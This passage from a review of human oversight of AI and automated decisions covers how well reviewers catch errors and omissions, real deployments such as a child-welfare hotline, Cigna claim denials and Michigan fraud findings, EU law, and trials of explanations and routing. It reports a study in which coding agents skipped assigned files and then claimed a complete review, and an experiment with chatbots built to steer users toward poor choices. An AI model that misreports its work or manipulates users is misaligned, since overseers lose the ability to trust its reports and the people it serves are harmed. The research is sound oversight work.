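One reason is that g-AMIE's notes left less to correct. g-AMIE listed the right condition first in 81.7% of its cases, according to an automated rating, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two groups of human clinicians. Edits improved the diagnosis in about a fifth or a sixth of the clinicians' cases. The reviewers did not know which notes came from an AI, so deference to a machine does not explain the difference.

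The independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, most often objecting that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately. Reviewing g-AMIE's work still produced better results than reviewing the human clinicians' work in the same way, though the clinicians were not used to this arrangement. It also took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study.

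Reviewers could use the transcript to check everything the note reported about the interview, but not to learn about symptoms that had never come up. Each scenario had a list of ten "red flag" symptoms that a good interviewer should ask about. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either group of clinicians, so it typically missed three or four. A reviewer could notice that a question was missing, but could get the answer only through a follow-up consultation. The independent doctors judged that there was too little information to decide in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases, which suggests that most of the missing questions did not change what the reviewer should have done.

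### Why omissions are hard to find

An omission is harder to check for than a false statement because nothing in the text indicates it. Suppose an AI summarises a 300-page insurance claim file in a letter with ten statements, each with a page reference. A clerk can check every statement by looking up ten pages, but to find out whether the letter leaves out something important, the clerk must read the whole file or already know what to look for. Page references therefore make false statements much quicker to find but do little to reveal omissions.

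This kind of omission in the AI's text tends to lead the reviewer to make an omission error, as unflagged medicines did in the prescribing experiment.

A reviewer who doesn't read the whole source has to compare the draft with their own idea of what it should contain. According to the theory of channeled attention, that idea covers only what the reviewer thinks is important. For example, a clerk who has never thought about currencies will not notice that a letter leaves out whether a bill was in yen or euros.

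In most of the failed recipe searches from the web-agent studies, the agent had not scrolled down to the section that listed appetizers. A participant could confirm that every recipe on the agent's list contained tuna without discovering that others were missing. A participant in the third study reported more or less trusting the agent to search completely, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

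One remedy is for the agent to list what it did not do or could not find. Participants in the second study liked the specification partly because it listed such gaps. But agents do not always disclose them. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. So in more than half of all runs, a person relying on the agent's report could not have learned from it that files had been skipped.

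Another remedy is an informed opponent, like the second adviser in the debate experiments. For the clerk, this would be a colleague or second system that has read the same file and has a reason to look for what is missing.

None of these studies compared how many false statements and omissions people caught in matched sets. The argument that people find omissions harder to catch is based on the effort of searching and on scattered examples, but a test of AI reviewers has produced more direct evidence.

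### AI systems as reviewers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. One deleted sentence had explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak then had 11 AI reviewers look for problems. Some of these reviewers were the same model with different settings. The best caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 reviewers caught 93, because they often missed different errors.

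The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration (the plan researchers publish before collecting data) and a declaration that the paper reported every measure. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured anything else, but none of the systems raised this. The systems did catch other deletions.

The systems saw only the altered papers, but having the originals might not have solved the problem. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models received both the original and the shortened document and still did poorly at spotting what was missing.

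The benchmark measured error detection but not false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of its other comments were justified. Pooling several systems' comments would catch more errors, but an editor would have to read far more comments to find them.

AI reviewers can do very well when they can see the relevant evidence. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each recommendation named a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, and the evidence was short excerpts from customer reviews. Elaborate accounts of how the recommendation had been checked led models to reject more correct recommendations, but not to miss more errors. The most elaborate account included a false claim that the requirement the restaurant failed had been double-checked. The models still caught all the errors with this account, and across the experiment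 98% of their catches named the right requirement.

The people who reviewed the web agent's answers tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. But the tasks were very different. Each model received a handful of excerpts, always including the one that exposed the error, while the people had long traces and the open web to search.

When the excerpts did not show which restaurant they described, about 60% of the models' false rejections included this as a reason. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt removed that reason and many of the false rejections. False rejections still became more common as the account grew more elaborate, mostly in the three models with downloadable weights. The accounts had almost no effect on the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

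## Records of deployed systems

Experimenters know which recommendations are wrong because they plant the errors or choose cases with known answers. An organisation that uses an AI every day may have only a log of what the system recommended and what the reviewer did. Such a log is enough to calculate the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, but that rate alone is very weak evidence of how many errors they catch.

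### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose that 50 of the claims system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a clerk accepts 950 and rejects 50. The agreement rate is 95%, and any of these clerks could have produced it:

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who reviews perfectly | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Clerk who rejects one in 20 at random, unread | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 5% |
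| Clerk who rejects only correct recommendations | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The general formula is

agreement rate = 1 − eD − (1 − e)F

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, D is the error detection rate and F is the false rejection rate. The log gives the left side, but many combinations of e, D and F fit it.

A very high agreement rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can have caught. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a clerk rejects only 1% of all recommendations, the clerk catches at most a fifth of the errors. A lower rate is much less informative. The clerk who caught 30 of 50 wrong denials had an agreement rate of 87.5%, and a manager might wrongly prefer a colleague who agreed more often.

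Records of decision time have a similar limit. They can show that a clerk who decided in one second did not read a long file, but not that a clerk who took ten minutes absorbed its contents. The click records in the spacecraft experiments could not show this kind of understanding either.

Measuring detection requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can learn this from a known software fault, from later outcomes, or from an audit in which someone decides a sample of cases again with the full data. The audit sample must include recommendations that reviewers accepted, since those contain the errors they missed. Outcomes are often missing for some cases. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

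### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the most encouraging evidence from a deployed system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect.

In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models calculated it from county records. One predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other whether someone would call about the child again. Screeners saw the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

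The fault caused some of the database queries that supplied the models' inputs to wrongly return zero, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Most of the scores that screeners had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off. A few inputs had also changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new suspect in the case.

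The analysis covered 11,802 reports. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, those already under investigation and those without a score.

Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Afterward, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

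They also compensated for many scores that were too low. These are the results for reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

| | Investigated | Accepted for services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that screeners were right to investigate more of the underestimated cases. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever removal score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

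Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all labels and 43% of the false ones. Treating 43% as the error detection rate and 34% as the false rejection rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.24. This is slightly too low, because the 34% includes the false labels. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for the underestimated scores in the table.

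These sensitivities are also rough because a false label is a mistake about the score, and a family whose correct score is 16 may still need a visit.

The screeners had the details of the call and could look up hundreds of items in the county's records, which still held the correct history that the models had lost. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions contributed to the result, but they could not vary them. All the screeners had access to the data, so the study cannot show how much worse they would have done without it, or how well newer staff who had always worked with a score would do.

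The result also does not show that screeners noticed anything wrong with a score. If they decided mainly from the call and the records, and gave the score modest weight, their decisions would still follow the correct score more closely than a faulty one. This would protect the families as well as noticing the errors would, but it would not necessarily lead anyone to repair the software.

The study contains no sign that screeners discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, since they could then have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. They also warn that a convenient list of inputs might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. As in the heart-sound experiment, people corrected individual errors without necessarily recognising a fault in the model.

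De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of courts in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Like the screeners, judges corrected errors in one direction more than in the other. They tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Insurance claims denied in bulk

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had a job much like the invented clerk's. The company's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. When the two do not match, a company doctor can approve a denial. PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that it is an "algorithm".

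In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors used its claim-review system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and one of them denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not see patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor.

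Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with statements from both sides, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that doctors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list does not include patients' medical records, so even by Cigna's account, the doctors may have seen little more than the information the system had used.

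The codes on a bill can leave out the reason for a test. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor then read the patient's medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified.

Neither the internal records that ProPublica described nor the court filings give an error rate, and one overturned denial is not enough to estimate one. A mismatch can be a valid reason to refuse payment, and the former executive who developed the system said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, but this is weak evidence that the other denials were correct, since many people, according to former employees, pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather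 than contest it.

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it denied claims without a proper medical review by a doctor. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, removed three of the six plaintiffs from the dispute about PxDx because they had not answered Cigna's evidence that the system did not handle their claims. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let other parts of the case continue, including a claim that Cigna broke its duty to policyholders. According to Courthouse News, he let them continue because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. On a motion to dismiss, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors reviewed claims.

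Another plaintiff left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and two remain. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs request class-action status by October 29, 2026. The court had earlier set trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

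Michigan has published the error figures that are missing from the Cigna case, because the state went back and decided its cases again. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer program looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It decided some cases alone and referred others to staff. The results of the final review appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

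| | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The higher figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases.

Findings that involved an investigator were much more likely to be upheld in the review, but this does not measure how well investigators caught the computer's errors. The table includes only people whom the agency penalised, so it omits cases where an investigator caught an error and cleared the person. The computer may also have referred stronger cases to investigators.

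The figures are compatible with very different detection rates. If 85% of the cases referred to investigators were wrong, as in the first row, and investigators upheld every correct one, they would have had to reject about 86% of the wrong ones to bring the share of wrong cases among those upheld down to 44%. But if only 44% of the referred cases were wrong, investigators could have upheld every case and produced the same result.

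Investigators had more information than the computer did. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigators' cases as involving staff and contact with the claimant. Even so, the agency reversed thousands of the investigators' findings, many of them for the same reason.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covered 14,454 cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of these reversals concerned wages that it had averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she reported no wages.

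This error came from the model's averaging rule, and a person who applied the same rule would repeat it in every such case. The employer's weekly wage records could expose the error, but the agency often had difficulty obtaining them. A reviewer could also have exposed it by questioning the rule, without looking at any particular claim. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new.

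The reversals do not prove that all these people were innocent. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging practice, and the agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In most of the final review's reversals, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The state stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

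### Job-seekers' profiles in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Counsellors met each person, asked the questions and entered the answers. They could change the resulting profile but almost never did.

Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz examined Poland's scheme for profiling unemployed people in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. According to official figures, counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 of the computer's profiles. Researchers attributed this to a lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective.

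Counsellors cannot have corrected more profiles than they overrode, so if 5% of the profiles were wrong, they corrected at most a fifth of those. The true share is unknown, and it is hard even to define a wrong profile without knowing which kind of help would have worked best for someone. The record shows that counsellors rarely overrode the system. It is plausible that they approved many wrong profiles, but the override rate alone cannot prove it.

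The log could also understate counsellors' influence. A counsellor who expected an unsuitable profile could, in principle, have entered an answer differently, which would not have appeared as an override in the official figures.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019. The ruling concerned whether the rules belonged in a statute and did not address the accuracy of the profiles.

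### Scientists checking AI agents

A person who checks an AI agent's work may have to judge both the result and how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the figures fell within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer.

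A reviewer who saw only the output would have accepted it, even if they knew the right answer. The scientists found the problem when they reconstructed what the agent had done. Because the answer was correct, it was not a case-level error by the usual definition. But an agent that used this shortcut on other groups of flies would often be wrong, so auditing the method could reveal a fault that auditing this answer would miss.

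In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher used a graph of the left and right legs as a quick cross-check. The legs should alternate, so if the lines on the graph don't, something has gone wrong.

This check can catch a large mistake, but it may miss a shift of a single video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between a program that numbers frames from 0 and another that starts at 1. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but every label is off by one frame.

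Reading everything an agent did can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Checking the answer directly might have been faster than reading them.

Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can do, see enough of its actions, have control over its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. They found that the builders of the agents they observed tended to emphasise intervention, for example by adding approval prompts, and to neglect people's knowledge of the system and their ability to observe it.

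The fieldwork shows how these failures happen, but not how often. The scientists had also designed the tasks themselves and were looking for mistakes. People who use an agent to save time may know less about the correct method than these scientists did, and have less reason to reconstruct the agent's steps.

### What the law requires a reviewer to see and do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

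- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

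Article 14 does not explicitly give the reviewer a right to see the underlying data. A regulator could argue that a clerk who never sees a file cannot detect anomalies in how the system reads it. But a company could reply that someone else monitors the totals and the clerk needs only enough information to interpret each recommendation. The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own, since warnings did not prevent most omission errors in the spacecraft experiments.

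The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to requiring access to the data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

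European data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 to prevent companies from avoiding the rules on automated decisions with a token signature. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who sees only "deny claim, risk 0.82" does not meet that description. The guidelines are not legislation, but they indicate how the authorities interpret it.

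In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A company that calculates scores can therefore be subject to the rules on automated decisions even if a person at another company makes the final decision.

### Ben Green's objection

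In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that laws like these assume they can. On his reading of the evidence, people follow wrong advice, override good advice and often fail to improve the final decision.

Green also argues that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. If a government can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, it has less reason to ask whether it should use the system at all. The official may also take the blame for errors that the system's design made hard to catch. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

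Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. Green also proposed that the public should then be able to review that justification. The proposal would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution.

The child-welfare study is evidence against the broadest version of his claim, since trained screeners with access to correct records offset many faulty scores. The study is harder to use in defence of a general legal duty, because a law that only requires someone to approve each decision would cover both the Allegheny screeners and a doctor who signs denials in bulk, whose chances of catching an error are very different.

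Another reply is that oversight can work if the law specifies the conditions for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues propose four such conditions, including sufficient knowledge of the situation. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues for institutions that guard against these failures, for instance by having people decide collectively and making overseers accountable.

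These replies narrow the disagreement with Green, because he does not object to human involvement that is backed by evidence. The remaining dispute is whether a government should adopt a system first and improve its oversight later, or wait until it has tested that oversight. Under Green's approach, a claims office would first measure how many wrong denials its clerks catch with the files, workload and authority they will have at work.

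## Trials of ways to improve detection

Suppose the claims office makes that measurement and finds that its clerks miss most of the wrong denials. It could try having the system give its reasons, so that a clerk can spot a bad one.

### Explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same price from the model. Some also saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom.

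In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who could not.

The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and the difference almost disappeared. A claims system could add a similar note when an X-ray bill is more than a hundred times the usual amount. The note would help even a clerk who cannot open the file, and its programmers would not have to think of currencies.

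A language model's written reasons can make people defer to it more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition. They worked without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it. They could always read the entry itself.

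Evaluators followed the recommendations more often when given reasons for them, but made no better decisions than with the recommendations alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports an increase of 12 percentage points for subjective criteria and none for objective ones. Perhaps the reasons mattered most when evaluators had no facts to check them against.

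The versions of the study differ on whether written reasons cancelled the benefit of AI help. According to the conference paper, evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. With written reasons, evaluators rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion is the only available standard, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

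Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern among 320 people who predicted students' results or adults' incomes. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions seemed to rise at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive also didn't change accuracy, and people took longer to decide with them.

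An explanation can also make people more suspicious of an AI without helping them detect its errors. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants read biographies and judged whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words such as "she" instead of words about the job, but those overrides were no more accurate.

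Explanations help people catch an AI's errors when they make its answers quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people look for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. People accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one on easy mazes, but explanations reduced these mistakes on hard mazes, especially when they were easier to follow. Someone who sees only the AI's chosen exit must solve the maze to check it, but can quickly trace a route drawn on the maze.

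The rule for cross-checks given earlier connects these results. If an explanation halves the time a check takes, it also halves the risk of error above which checking is worthwhile, for example from 10.6% to 5.3%, so the reviewer checks more. Fluent reasons that take as long to verify as the case itself leave that threshold unchanged, but if they lower the reviewer's estimate of the risk, the reviewer checks less.

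Eye-tracking results in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggest that people read explanations instead of checking the advice. Participants welcomed the explanations but looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. This had no clear effect on their decisions, as they did not accept significantly more advice.

The best kind of help also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), written explanations gave the best results on logical reasoning problems in words, where a reader can follow the argument. However, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in the same research, people caught only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities for the answers. But the differences between the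 four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the researchers dropped the word "persuasion" from their paper when they revised it.

When a clerk sees only the AI's output, an explanation makes checking easier only if the clerk can compare it with something they already know. For example, a clerk might doubt the figure in "The bill of nine million euros exceeds the policy limit", but "the cost is inconsistent with the treatment" gives them no figure to judge. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that hiding an AI's reasons can sometimes improve decisions, because a person who disagrees with the AI then has more reason to gather evidence. A clerk without access to the file would not get this benefit because they have no evidence to gather.

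### Judging the case first

People tend to rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, so some designers reverse the order. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a design for software that evaluates documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences.

The apartment experiments offer some support for this. In the third, participants estimated prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw it in the first two experiments, possibly because they had noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates. This compares separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test of the order.

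Other designs interrupt people without asking for a full answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these prompts, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One made people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the prompts led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. That looks more like a shift in criterion towards rejecting predictions than a gain in sensitivity. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an office that let its clerks choose might end up with a less effective design.

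In *AI Watchdog* (2026), people talked to chatbots that steered them towards poor choices. None of the interventions made people better at flagging the manipulation, but warnings during the conversation, without cognitive forcing, reduced the share of the chatbots' recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. In one scenario, 50% of people without warnings chose a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings. When the warnings were combined with cognitive forcing, the reduction in recommendations followed was not significant.

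Making it more work to reject an AI's answer than to accept it can discourage people from rejecting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than the others did. A claims office would create the same incentive if reviewers could approve a denial with one click but had to write a justification to reject it.

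Paying people for accuracy does not reliably improve error detection. Bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment and did not help the radiologists who read chest X-rays, although higher rewards did reduce reliance on wrong answers in the maze experiments. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, and sceptical people detected errors more reliably.

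The main drawback of judging first is that the reviewer does the whole job, so the AI saves no time. A clerk would need eight hours to read eighty claims at six minutes each.

In output-only review, a clerk cannot judge a claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, because they don't have the claim's data. At most, they could guess from the type of claim and what they already knew. A manager could still use the method on the system's totals. If the manager wrote down the share of claims they expected the company to deny in each country before looking at the table, they would find it hard to explain away a rate of 90% for Japan.

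### Choosing which cases people see

Reviewers who have too many cases to read carefully may have time to do so if they are given fewer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky work out which cases an AI should decide alone and what it should disclose about the others.

Their experiment concerned fact-checking. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. If it decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x decides correctly. The AI should decide a case alone when

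max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide it otherwise.

In one study, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw a probability from GPT-4o for each statement and could search the web. When the probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following GPT-4o.

People's overconfidence explained most of this. 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, but spending less time had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

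The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of different policies:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| People, with one of three signals, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% |

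A second experiment tested the five policies that involve people, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the cases gave almost all the benefit. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the cases added only 0.3 points.

People contributed little in any of these arrangements. Someone who called every statement true would have been right 65.4% of the time, almost as often as people working without the AI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy still assigns some cases to people, but is only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Experts with access to better data might contribute more.

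Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied routing in their employer's accounting system, where an AI sorts transactions into categories and bookkeepers confirm or correct its choices. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm the AI's answer. They then applied it to records from businesses not in its training data, to see what would happen if people reviewed only the 20% of transactions least likely to be confirmed. Of those, 92.5% needed correction.

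That figure is the predictive value of the routing, not its error detection rate. The published percentages imply the following for every 1,000 transactions:

| | Sent to a person | Accepted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer needed correction | 185 | 76 |
| AI's answer was right | 15 | 724 |

Bookkeepers would waste very little time, but they would never see 29.1% of the errors. Almost one in ten of the automatically accepted answers would be wrong. Routing by the AI's own confidence would be worse, letting through 36.3% of the errors, or about 95 per 1,000 transactions.

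The true number of missed errors could be higher, because the researchers could count an error only if a bookkeeper had corrected it. The second model was trained on the same corrections. If bookkeepers have always confirmed answers containing a certain kind of error, the model will rate such answers as safe.

Routing therefore works badly when an AI gives a wrong answer a high confidence score. Claims from Japan come with clear invoices and may get high scores, so the system would deny them without showing them to anyone. Calibration does not prevent this, because it can fail for claims from one country. A clerk who might have been surprised by a bill of nine million euros would no longer see it.

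### Planted errors

Reviewers of a good AI see few errors, and people often miss things that are rare. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In experiments published in 2007, the researchers traced the effect to a shift in criterion (people became more willing to say that nothing was there) rather than a loss of sensitivity. Later research found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

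To counter this, many airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial. The 2007 experiments somewhat support this approach. Short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

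A claims office could do the same by mixing denials it knows are wrong into the clerks' queue, telling the clerks immediately whether they caught each one, and cancelling these denials before they reach customers. The office would also learn how often its clerks detect those errors.

Planting errors can also lower the reward needed to keep reviewers checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a check takes six minutes and reveals any error, and reviewers earn a reward only for the errors they find. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers find an average of one error in every 20 checks, so the reward for each error must be worth at least two hours' effort. If 0.5% are wrong, it must be worth at least 20 hours' effort. Planting enough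 errors to raise the total to 5% would lower the required reward to two hours' effort.

The same research suggests that some organisations may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of a supporting experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. Planted errors could keep reviewers similarly alert without making the AI's real recommendations worse.

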